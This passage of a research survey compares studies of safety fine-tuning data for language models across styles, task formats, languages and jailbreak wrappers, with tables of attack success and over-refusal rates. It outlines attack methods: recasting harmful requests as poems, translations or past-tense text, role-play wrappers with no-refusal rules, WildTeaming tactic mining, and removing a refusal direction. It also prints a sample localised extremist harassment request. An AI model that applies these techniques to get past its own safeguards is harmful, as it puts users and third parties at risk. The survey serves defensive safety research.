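| Legal document | +70.5 / +44.5 / −6.4 | +56.7 / +9.6 / −8.6 | +43.7 / +5.8 / −4.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 / −13.7 / −50.5 | +13.2 / −6.9 / −34.0 | +16.0 / +11.2 / −10.5 |
| Code function | +11.4 / +3.7 / −0.9 | +36.0 / −1.7 / −8.4 | +2.9 / +0.9 / −3.0 |

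Matched examples did better than plain ones in all 18 cases and always brought attack success below its starting level. The advantage was about 51 points for the smallest model with legal documents, but less than half a point for Llama with lists. The plain examples are the original ones, which already vary in style and include some requests for lists, so they may have given some protection in the list style.

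Xiao and colleagues report that the starting models often answered harmful requests that asked for Shakespearean English. Fifty matched examples cut the rate of such answers by 50.5 percentage points for Qwen and 34.0 for Llama. In this style, the examples therefore taught refusals that the models had mostly lacked, rather than only preserving existing ones.

The paper presents SafeStyle as the only method that fully preserves safety on poem data, but its advantage there is small. A rival method, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a response, kept attack success on poems within 0.6 points of the starting level for all three models. However, models trained with the rival method learned some styles less well, and attack success against Gemma rose by 26.7 points on Shakespearean English.

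SafeStyle's models followed the new styles about as well as the other models, measured by how often an automatic judge preferred their answers to GPT-4o's. This comparison would reveal a model that refused ordinary requests for poems, but not one that refused a poem about killing weeds, because the researchers used no harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous.

Real fine-tuning data rarely has a single style. For two general instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca, the researchers took ten common word pairs from the style phrases in the data and had GPT-4o work one or more of them into each safety example. Compared with plain safety examples, these lowered attack success by less than one additional point on Dolly and by 1.2 to 5.8 additional points on Alpaca. Matching the style of the harmless data therefore helps much less when that data is already varied.

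### Matching a customer's task format

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can't choose the data. Eiras and colleagues studied data for specific tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and sentence completion, which a customer can reformat to make the model more obedient while the data still looks harmless. Llama 2 7B Chat still answered none of one set of harmful instructions after fine-tuning on the usual task formats, but often answered most of them after fine-tuning on the altered ones.

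Their method, Paraphrase, shows a language model four samples of the customer's data and asks it to rewrite a safety example in the same format. The table compares this with unmodified safety examples, also mixed in at 50%, for the altered format that did the most damage. It gives attack success rates for Llama 2 7B Chat on requests in that format.

| Customer's data | No safety examples | Unmodified | Rewritten |
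|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 84.4% | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| PIQA (sentence completion) | 79.8% | 77.1% | 0.2% |

On PIQA, the unmodified examples made almost no difference, even at this very high rate. In most cases, rewritten examples kept attack success below 5% at a mixing rate of only 1%. Rewritten examples also worked better for GPT-3.5 at a rate of 10%. With one altered format, attack success was 56.0% without safety examples, 23.9% with unmodified ones and 0% with rewritten ones.

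A customer might also mix formats. When Eiras and colleagues combined three altered formats in equal parts, unmodified safety examples did not help on either of two harmful test sets, while rewritten ones cut attack success to zero on the first and 4% on the second. The rewriter had apparently sampled enough of the data to cover all three formats.

Paraphrasing may require the provider to rewrite its whole safety set for every customer, and a customer could design data to mislead the rewriter. Models trained on the rewritten examples tended to refuse more harmless XSTest prompts than models trained on the originals, though fewer than the starting model, which refused 78%.

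Xiao and colleagues also tested Paraphrase, and it hardly improved on plain examples. In the legal style, Qwen's attack success rose by 43.6 points with Paraphrase and 44.5 with plain data. In the poem style, Llama did worse with Paraphrase than with plain data. The two studies used very different amounts of safety data, but the difference in how they rewrote requests probably matters as well. A rewriter shown four samples may imitate their tone without asking for a poem, whereas SafeStyle inserts the request for a poem directly. A developer who relies on free rewriting should therefore count how many of the rewritten requests have the intended form.

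### Safety examples for code, translation and classification

A request can also be recast as a different task. A model that refuses to write a hateful message may still translate or classify one. *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 205 harmful prompts divided among text generation, code, translation and classification. Before any fine-tuning, none of the models answered any text-generation prompts, but GPT-4o-mini answered 91.8% of the translation prompts and Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.4% of the classification prompts.

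The researchers fine-tuned each model in four runs, each on 1,000 harmless examples of one task. They then repeated the runs with an extra 20% of safety data, either from Bianchi and colleagues' text-generation set or from a new set covering all four tasks. The table shows attack success averaged over the four runs.

| Model and harmful task | No safety data | Text-only safety data | Multi-task safety data |
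|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, translation | 93% | 53% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, classification | 63% | 13% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, translation | 9% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, classification | 42% | 18% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 77% | 53% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, classification | 85% | 43% | 9% |

Both conditions used the same amount of safety data, so quantity can't explain the multi-task set's advantage. But the two sets also contain different requests. Jan and colleagues drew the multi-task requests from several datasets and used models without safety training to generate some of the prompts, so that set may cover more kinds of harm as well as more tasks. Rewriting the text-only requests as translation and classification tasks would have been a cleaner test.

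GPT-4o-mini had translated nearly all the harmful prompts before fine-tuning, so much of this improvement came from new refusals that it learned from the multi-task data. Whether it should refuse these requests is partly a matter of policy, because a content moderator may have good reason to translate or classify hateful and biased statements. Jan and colleagues drew many of their prompts from collections of such statements, and their judge counted any answer as a successful attack.

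Helpfulness on ordinary task prompts fell by no more than 4 points in ten of the twelve comparisons, and by about 12 points in the other two, both with Gemini. These prompts came from the same sources as the harmless training data, so the results show little about how the models would treat that moderator.

### What happens in forms without safety examples

So far, the rewritten examples have protected models against harmful requests in the same form as the examples. Xiao and colleagues also tested safety examples in one style against harmful requests in another. When they fine-tuned Llama on lists, the original mixed-style examples and examples with the style removed also reduced attack success. When they fine-tuned it on poems, only poem-style safety examples fully preserved its refusals. Protection therefore carried over between some styles, but not reliably.

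According to the paper's appendix, SafeStyle also works on unseen styles. After fine-tuning on news stories, average attack success over six styles fell by 1.6 points with matched safety examples and 1.0 with plain ones. After fine-tuning on legal documents, it fell by 1.5 and 0.9 points respectively. But the six styles include the one used in training, and matched examples did only 0.6 points better than plain ones each time.

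This small advantage is also hard to reconcile with the main results. For Llama and news stories, matched examples did 12.7 points better than plain ones on news-style requests. That alone should improve a six-style average by 12.7/6, or about 2.1 points. If both sets of results are right and measure the same thing, the matched examples must have done slightly worse than plain ones in the other five styles. The legal figures show the same discrepancy. Both kinds of safety data held attack success near its starting level, which is useful, but these results are not good evidence that matching one style gives extra protection in another.

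Jan and colleagues' text-only condition is a better test of new forms of request, although they didn't design it as one. The added refusals concerned text generation, and the harmful test prompts included translation and classification. The refusals carried over well in several cases. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on summaries, text-only safety data cut attack success on translation from 43% to 2%. But when they fine-tuned it on translation, attack success stayed at 98% despite the same safety data.

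A model may thus refuse harmful requests in a new form only until it is trained on many helpful answers in that form. This would also explain why plain safety examples failed so often against poems and altered task formats. Developers who plan to fine-tune on translations therefore have a good reason to include refusals of harmful translation requests.

It doesn't explain why models that had not been fine-tuned on anything unusual are vulnerable to requests in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesise that models represent the same request similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses, so refusals learned in English generalise to French more easily than to the past tense. They didn't measure the representations.

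None of these studies shows whether training on several rewritten forms of a request helps a model refuse a form missing from its training data. Researchers could test this with Jan and colleagues' four tasks. They could train one model on refusals for text generation, code and classification, and another on the same number of refusals for text generation alone, using the same seed requests for both. Comparing how often each model refuses harmful translation requests would show whether the variety helped.

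## Translating requests and adapting them to local settings

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in every language could train it in English alone and hope that the refusals carry over. The developer could also translate the training examples into a few major languages, or into as many as the translation software can handle. A third option is to adapt the examples to each country, so that a request for propaganda in German, for example, names a German movement.

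English-only data is the cheapest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected that refusals learned in English generalise easily to other languages, and if they are right, translation would add little. Local adaptation changes the content of a request as well as its form, so it partly amounts to collecting new requests.

Producing this data is also difficult in practice because a model with good safety training often refuses to translate a harmful request or rewrite it for another country.

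### Building MSafeTemp from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the harmful words before translating. To make their dataset, MSafeTemp (October 2026), they had a language model substitute labelled slots for the few words that made each English request harmful. The model then translated the template, wrote two paraphrases of it and filled the slots in the new language. A model from a different family checked the results along the way.

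The table follows one of their examples, with the German put back into English. The benign row is an invented addition.

| Stage | Request |
|---|---|
| English seed | Write a message urging students to join in bullying a classmate. |
| English template | Write a message urging [target group] to join in the [harmful activity] of a [victim role]. |
| German template | Write a message calling on [target group] to take part in [harmful activity] against [victim role]. |
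| Harmful version | Write a message calling on local football fans to take part in coordinated harassment of the opposing referee. |
| Benign version | Write a message calling on local football fans to take part in a friendly match against the visiting team. |
| Local version | Write an appeal to the Identitarian Movement to join a harassment campaign against "passport Germans". |

The Identitarian Movement is a far-right group, and "passport Germans" is a far-right insult for naturalised citizens. Olmo-3-7B, an open model, refused all five ordinary harmful versions of this template but wrote the appeal when given the local version. The local version also has different wording and asks a real extremist movement to act, so the German names may not be the only reason the model complied.

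Each seed has three templates per language, and each template gets up to five sets of harmful fills, for up to 15 harmful variants per seed in each language. The model writes out each variant in full because inserting words into a template would produce ungrammatical sentences in many languages. Local names come from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists groups, events and institutions. The checking model accepted local names for only 28% of the training templates. It also rejected almost half of the benign versions, mostly because they were still unsafe.

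The researchers expanded 2,500 seeds from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, and split the training and test data by seed. They also expanded 200 seeds from the HarmBench benchmark into 216,486 test prompts in 60 languages. There are far fewer distinct requests than prompts, since all the training prompts come from 2,000 seeds.

### How current open models respond in other languages

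Neuwinger and colleagues tested several open models, with one response per prompt. The table compares attack success on the English templates with the average over their translations, using only seeds they had kept out of training.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
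| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 11.9% | 5.6% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 10.7% |

Olmo answered almost none of the English HarmBench prompts, but it answered 2.4% of the French versions and 25.8% of the Albanian ones, so a developer who tested it only in English would overestimate its safety. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS almost never failed in any language, although GPT-OSS also refused 32% of the benign HarmBench prompts and 45% of the benign WildGuardMix ones.

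On the WildGuardMix prompts, attacks on Llama succeeded 11.9% of the time in English and 1.2% in Dutch. The lower rate in Dutch probably reflects a general tendency to refuse, since Llama also refused 50.2% of the benign prompts in Dutch, compared with 1.3% in English.

According to the paper, translated WildGuardMix prompts succeed 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the original English seeds against Olmo, Gemma and the two Apertus models. These ratios also include the effect of new fills and paraphrases. Compared with English prompts made in the same way, the translated prompts succeed about 1.7 to 3.3 times as often, which is a better estimate of the effect of language.

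### What local details add

Requests adapted to local settings had lower average attack success than ordinary translations for five of the seven models on HarmBench and six of the seven on WildGuardMix.

Neuwinger and colleagues also inserted the local names while changing the rest of the template only where grammar required, to separate the effect of the names from that of the rewording around them. The names made little difference to how often the attacks worked. Across twelve languages, the attack success rate against Apertus-8B was 11.2% with ordinary fills and 13.1% with local ones, and against Olmo-3.1-32B it was 14.0% and 13.3%.

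The local fills changed which attacks worked. Of the requests that succeeded with at least one kind of fill, fewer than half succeeded with both. Of those that succeeded with only one kind, about 45% succeeded with the local fills. The researchers conclude that local data exposes model failures that translation alone can't.

That conclusion needs a second batch of ordinary fills as a control, because two batches of ordinary fills would probably disagree as well. On the WildGuardMix prompts, templates that failed with some ordinary fills but not others accounted for between 60% and 92% of each model's unsafe answers. If local and ordinary fills were interchangeable, the failures that occurred with only one kind would be split about evenly between the two, which is close to what happened. The control would show how much of the disagreement comes from the local names.

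One reason to still use local requests in training is that a model may not recognise a regional slur, and training on translated English requests would not fix this. But the attack success rates don't show that a local example is more useful than another ordinary one.

### Training on the multilingual data

The researchers then fine-tuned several open models on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to benign requests and general instructions. For Apertus, the mixture contained 2.26 million examples, including about 208,000 refusals. They trained Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000 examples with the same proportions. After this supervised stage, they applied DPO to pairs of responses sampled from the fine-tuned model.

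The table gives averages over all 60 languages of the HarmBench prompts, along with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model and stage | Attack success | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, as released | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| After supervised training | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| After DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, as released | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
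| After supervised training | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| After DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| After supervised training | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| After DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |

Supervised training produced most of the fall in attack success, but it also raised over-refusal, which DPO then reduced. Olmo's average over-refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 28.4%, while its English rate stayed at 10.3%. Testing harmless prompts only in English would not have shown this rise.

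Mathematics scores fell by between 7 and 16 points after both stages. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data may have caused the drop, and one of their other runs supports this. The base version of Apertus-v1.5, a newer model, scored 67.6% before fine-tuning, 58.0% after training on the full mixture and 66.8% after training on the safety data alone. But the older Apertus base model's score fell from 49.9% to about 45% with either dataset, so the safety data may also have contributed to the loss.

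### Languages left out of training

Of HarmBench's 60 languages, 16 never appear in the safety training data, which allows a comparison with the 43 non-English languages that do. The table shows attack success on translated prompts before training and after both stages.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
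| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The test requests were also new, so this is good evidence that the training improved refusals in languages it didn't cover. Some of those languages are easy cases, such as Bosnian, which is very close to two languages in the training data, Croatian and Serbian. But the success rate of attacks on Llama also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known relatives, and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian.

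The transfer wasn't uniform. In Hausa, another held-out language, the success rate of attacks on Apertus fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. Results could also worsen in a language included in training, as in Amharic, where the success rate of attacks on Olmo rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. This may be because Olmo's Amharic was originally too poor to produce a useful harmful answer.

These results don't show that the translations were necessary, because none of the runs used only the English examples and there was no comparison of one language with many at the same number of examples. English refusals alone might have lowered attack success in Basque just as much, and so might tens of thousands of refusals in any mixture of languages.

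### Checks by experts and by other judges

Experts with experience in safety work who spoke the languages well made 600 judgements on prompts in 11 languages. They endorsed 91% of the harmful labels and 65% of the benign ones. They called 19% of the benign labels wrong and were unsure about another 12%, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful. Some of the over-refusal in the training results may therefore be reasonable caution.

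The experts rated the wording 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness on average, but only 3.38 in Greek. Each language had one or two raters. Ten of the 11 languages were European and the other was Chinese, so we can't tell from this study whether the prompts sound natural in Yoruba or Bengali, where automatic translation may be less reliable.

The researchers also checked the model that judged the responses by having two other models judge 5,000 of them again. On harmful requests, agreement with the main judge was only moderate, with kappa scores of 40 and 46 out of 100. The main judge was stricter because it also counted partly compliant answers and answers with both harmful and legitimate uses.

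The measured language gap depended on the judge. For the released Apertus-8B on HarmBench, attack success was 4.1 points higher in translation than in English according to the main judge, but 1.6 points lower according to Llama Guard 4. The two training stages together reduced attack success according to every judge, and the reduction was between 6.5 and 17 points according to the two additional judges.

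### English-only training in RefusEU

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared English-only training with training in several languages. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. They translated a few initial examples and instructions, then had models write new harmful requests in each language. Each request is paired with a refusal and a harmful answer for DPO.

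They started from Llama models that others had already altered to remove refusals, so that earlier safety training would be less likely to hide the effect of the new data. The table gives average attack success for six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese), which have plenty of text for training models, and six lower-resource ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

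| Training data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| High-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

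The paper concludes that English-only training isn't enough. After such training, the 70B model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training in all twelve languages reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

By the paper's own figures, the balanced set of twelve languages gave the 8B model the highest average attack success of the four training sets, at 3.5%, although the text states that this set gave the lowest for both models. English-only training gave 2.5% with a twelfth of the examples.

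Even the 70B comparison can't separate the effect of adding languages from the effect of adding examples. The balanced set has 12 times as many examples as the English set, and because the models wrote new requests in each language, it also has far more distinct requests. A fairer test would spread 2,889 examples over the 12 languages, about 241 in each, and compare the result with the English-only run. If the balanced model still did better in Slovenian, the number of examples couldn't be the reason.

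English-only training also cut the share of the 8B model's answers that were in the language of the question, by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal still protects users who write in Slovenian from harmful content, but the model is less useful if it answers their ordinary questions in English too.

RefusEU's training data contains only harmful requests, and the main safety results don't measure over-refusal. In a later test by Neuwinger and colleagues, a Llama model trained on RefusEU had an average attack success rate of 0.0% on MultiJail, a benchmark of translated harmful requests, in nine languages besides English. Eight of those languages, including Thai and Swahili, are not in RefusEU. The refusals may have generalised remarkably well, or the model may have started refusing harmless requests too.

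### Transfer between related languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Each language has 2,889 training examples, so these runs are the best evidence on the effect of language with quantity held constant. The table shows attack success for some of these runs, with averages over all twelve test languages.

| Training language | Spanish | Portuguese | Czech | Lithuanian | Latvian | Average |
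|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| French | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 1.9% | 7.6% | 18.0% | 23.8% | 8.3% |
| Portuguese | 2.1% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 20.9% | 26.1% | 11.5% |
| Lithuanian | 18.6% | 14.9% | 15.1% | 5.0% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Latvian | 26.1% | 22.1% | 23.9% | 18.0% | 8.1% | 20.8% |

The paper reports better transfer between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Models trained on either language had low attack success in the other, which is some evidence for this. But training on English or French gave even lower attack success in both, so part of the explanation may be that refusals are easy to restore in Spanish and Portuguese. Lithuanian and Latvian are also closely related, yet training on English protected each of them much better than training on the other did.

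Training on English data even worked better than training on a language's own data in seven of eleven cases, including Lithuanian and Latvian. This is evidence that a lower-resource language doesn't always need its own examples. But Llama had learned to refuse before others removed its refusals, and training in English may have been the easiest way to restore them. A model with no earlier safety training might depend more on examples in each language.

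### A shared direction for refusal

The method for removing refusals also provides evidence about how languages share them. For each prompt, a model produces a list of numbers that represents its internal state at a given layer. Averaging these states over harmful prompts $H$ and harmless prompts $B$, and subtracting, gives a refusal direction:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

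Here $h(x)$ is the model's state for prompt $x$, and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat r)\hat r$ removes the component along $\hat r$, and the model mostly stops refusing. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that removing a direction computed from English prompts also disables refusals in other languages.

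The RefusEU starting models are consistent with this. Removing refusals raised average attack success across the twelve languages from 10% to 59% for the 8B model and from 3% to 68% for the 70B model. The effect varied by language, and in German the altered 8B model answered only 26% of harmful requests.

A shared direction implies that a model uses some of the same mechanisms to refuse in different languages, which would help to explain why training in one language improves refusals in others. But harmful requests may not activate those mechanisms equally in every language. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along $\hat r$ exceeds 5. An English request might reach 8 while its Swahili translation reaches only 3. Removing the direction would disable refusals in any language that had them, but the model would answer the Swahili request even with the direction intact. English training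 could raise the Swahili request above 5 by making the model more sensitive to harm in general, or it could leave it at 3.

### Safety pathways shared with English

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that connect a harmful request in a language other than English to a refusal. They used prompts in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. For each language, they first found neurons that contributed strongly to refusals of 802 jailbreak requests but not to helpful answers to 1,000 ordinary ones.

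They then looked for links between these neurons in neighbouring layers. One test was whether two neurons were active together more consistently on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. Another was whether changing the first neuron's activity changed the second's. The links for a language make up its safety pathway, and those that also appear in the English pathway are shared.

To test whether the shared links mattered, they set the neurons involved to their average activity on ordinary prompts. On a translated set of harmful requests, this raised attack success from 31.4% to 52.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.5% to 91.7% for Qwen3-8B. Doing the same to an equal number of random links in Llama-3.1-8B left attack success at 31.2%. Languages that shared more links with English tended to have lower attack success before this change.

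It is unclear why disabling Qwen's whole pathway in each language raised attack success to only 82.7%, since the whole pathway includes the shared part. The remaining links may do something other than support refusals. The method may also fail to separate recognising harm from writing a refusal, because the harmful examples all came with refusals and the ordinary ones with helpful answers. Some of the neurons could help write apologies and have little to do with recognising harm.

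Miao and colleagues used the pathways to choose which weights to train, updating less than 1% of them. On MultiJail, their method cut Gemma-2-9B's average attack success rate across five languages from 12.3% to 2.3%, while ordinary supervised training only reduced it to 11.2%. With their method, the rate fell from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili.

The standard methods worked unevenly across languages. After DPO, the success rate of MultiJail attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20.3% to 3.2% in Chinese but only from 37.8% to 37.1% in Swahili. On the other set of harmful requests, the Swahili rate for the same model fell from 48.6% to 18.2%. The small Swahili improvement on MultiJail is a reason to try more Swahili examples, but it doesn't prove that a shortage of them was the cause.

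### Learning from the model's own English answers

Collecting good refusals in every language is expensive. Self-distillation can avoid this expense by using the model's behaviour in English as the target. In a simple version, the developer translates the request and trains the model to respond to the translation as it does to the English original, so nobody has to write or translate a refusal.

This method can pass on only what the model already does in English. Olmo-3.1-32B's English responses would be a good source of refusals, because it refuses almost every English HarmBench request. Llama-3.3-70B's would be a poor source for Dutch, because it already answers fewer harmful requests in Dutch than in English, although they might help reduce its over-refusal. Miao and colleagues also object that methods that match one pair of languages at a time generally need many good responses and separate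 training for each new language.

Results for MPO, a related method, show how hard it is to judge this approach across studies. MPO also uses a stronger language to supervise weaker ones, but through rewards. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, it cut Gemma-2-9B's average attack success on MultiJail from 12.3% to 7.4%. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public Llama model trained with MPO and found an average attack success of 3.9% outside English, slightly higher than the starting model's 3.3%.

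### Why the studies disagree

MSafeTemp's results suggest that refusals transfer easily to new languages, while RefusEU warns that they don't transfer reliably from English. Some of this disagreement disappears when the models are of similar size. MSafeTemp trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and RefusEU's 8B model also did well in languages missing from its training data. The clearest failure of English-only training was in RefusEU's 70B model. It is unclear why the larger model transferred its refusals less well. The 8B model often switched away from the language of the question, while the 70B model nearly always answered in it, so the smaller model may have been falling back on refusals it had learned in English.

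The training data also differed. MSafeTemp's held-out languages benefited from training examples in 43 languages besides English, so their improvement doesn't contradict a failure of English-only training. The MSafeTemp experiments also mostly started from models that could already refuse, whereas the RefusEU models had to recover refusals that others had removed.

RefusEU covers only European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and even its lower-resource ones have far more text online than Hausa or Swahili. Easy transfer from English to Polish is therefore weak evidence about transfer to Hausa, where one of the MSafeTemp models improved much less than in other languages.

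Differences between the tests may be larger than any of these effects. On the English part of MultiJail, Miao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 14.6% for Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o as the judge, while Neuwinger and colleagues measured 1.6% for the same model with a different judge. This 13-point gap within English is larger than most of the gaps between languages in either study, so only comparisons within a study are very informative about how well refusals transfer.

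## Adding requests wrapped in jailbreak framing

A jailbreak wrapper is framing that a user puts around a harmful request to get a model to comply. It adds material to the prompt, whereas putting the request in the past tense or in French only changes how it is worded. The added material might be a character for the model to play, a story that makes the request look legitimate, a rule against refusing, or a long list of harmless tasks with the harmful one in the middle. The model has to find the request within this material and refuse it despite instructions to comply.

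Unlike a paraphrase, a wrapper such as a role-play scenario can also be reused for thousands of requests, including harmless ones. A model trained only on wrapped harmful requests can therefore reach a low loss by refusing anything that looks like role play. Wrapping and paraphrasing can overlap, because many attackers also reword the request. For example, an attacker may request a scene for a novel about a counterfeiter without ever asking directly for instructions on counterfeiting.

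### Mining tactics from real conversations

Peng and colleagues generated many variants of a single observed jailbreak. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and two other universities instead collected thousands of jailbreak tactics and recombined them. They describe this method, WildTeaming, in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024).

They started with two public collections of real chatbot conversations and took the single-turn ones that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. To remove requests that any model would refuse, they sent the prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew harmful answers. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 jailbreak tactics. They then used GPT-4 to extract the plain request from each prompt in the full set, mark the known tactics in it and define any new ones.

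This produced 105,438 instances of tactics, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters. For example, some users opened with a content warning, and others hid the harm in a joke. The average prompt used 6.3 tactics, compared with 1.8 in a sample from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data.

The clusters probably cover only part of what users have tried. The two collections contained 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, and only about 741 appeared in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap between two samples to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same formula gives 2,526 × 3,903 / 741, or about 13,000 clusters in total. This rough figure is likely an underestimate, because common tactics are more likely to appear in both collections.

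The researchers built each attack by picking several tactics at random and having a language model apply them to a plain harmful request. Two classifiers then discarded rewrites that drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. In a trial on a small open model, these filters cut the average number of tries per successful attack from 3.6 to 2.5.

WildTeaming succeeded against GPT-4 on 79.9% of 159 harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR, an older method in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt to get past another. The methods differed more in the variety of their successful attacks. The researchers measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five clearly different successful attacks within 30 tries. The average of these five rates was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR.

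### Four types of training example

The researchers used WildTeaming to make a public training set, WildJailbreak, with about 262,000 prompts and responses of four types.

| | Harmful, with refusals | Harmless, with helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Wrapped | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain requests. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk, and the harmless ones either share vocabulary with harmful requests or discuss sensitive topics innocently. The wrapped requests are versions of the plain ones, and each wrapped harmful request combines two to seven jailbreak tactics. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, and the researchers reused its refusal of each plain harmful request for the wrapped versions.

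They then fine-tuned a base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed all refusals, plus 50,000 examples of each type. For comparison, they trained other models without some of the types. The first three columns of results show attack success on plain requests from the HarmBench benchmark, on older role-play templates known as "Do Anything Now" (DAN), and on 2,000 new WildJailbreak prompts. The last column shows how many harmless wrapped requests each model refused.

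| Safety data | Plain requests | DAN templates | WildJailbreak | Harmless wrapped requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Plain, both kinds | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Wrapped, harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Wrapped, both kinds | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Plain and wrapped, harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
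| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Plain and wrapped examples each protected the model mainly against requests of their own kind. Training on plain examples almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but more than half of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked. Training on wrapped examples stopped nearly all of those attacks, but a fifth or more of the plain requests still succeeded. In *AttentionSwitch*, by contrast, training on plain requests was enough to block wrapped ones. That defence adjusted models that had already been trained to refuse, whereas this Llama model was learning to refuse for the first time.

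Without the harmless wrapped examples, models refused more than half of harmless wrapped requests, presumably because they had learned to refuse the wrapper. A developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed this, because its harmless prompts have no wrappers. The model trained on wrapped harmful requests alone refused 7.2% of those prompts, and the model trained on both harmful and harmless wrapped requests refused 6.8%.

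Adding the harmless examples also cut attack success on the DAN templates, from 44.3% to 16.0% with wrapped data and from 36.7% to 14.0% with plain and wrapped data together. A model that has learned to refuse whenever it recognises a WildJailbreak-style wrapper may not recognise a DAN template. Training on harmless requests that use the same tactics means the model has to base its refusals on the request itself. This is some of the best evidence so far that contrast in the training data helps refusals generalise. The models with harmless examples did train on more data, but the extra examples all taught compliance, so their number alone is unlikely to explain the increase in refusals.

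These results don't show that the training protects against new kinds of jailbreak framing. The WildJailbreak test prompts came from the same process as the training data. The DAN templates came from another source, but chatbot users had widely shared similar role plays, so the mined tactics probably include many of those the templates use.

### How much wrapped data, and who still uses it

The researchers also varied the amount of safety data while keeping 150,000 general examples. Adding 2,000 safety examples noticeably improved the model's behaviour, but it took up to 60,000 to raise its score above 95%. The score averages the share of harmful requests that fail and the share of harmless requests that the model answers, across both plain and wrapped prompts.

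Sixty thousand examples is far more than the few hundred that suffice for plain requests, though about half of them were presumably harmless. Safety examples also rose from about 1% to 29% of the data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their proportion. The model largely kept its general ability even with 200,000 safety examples. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, and its win rate on a test of instruction following fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

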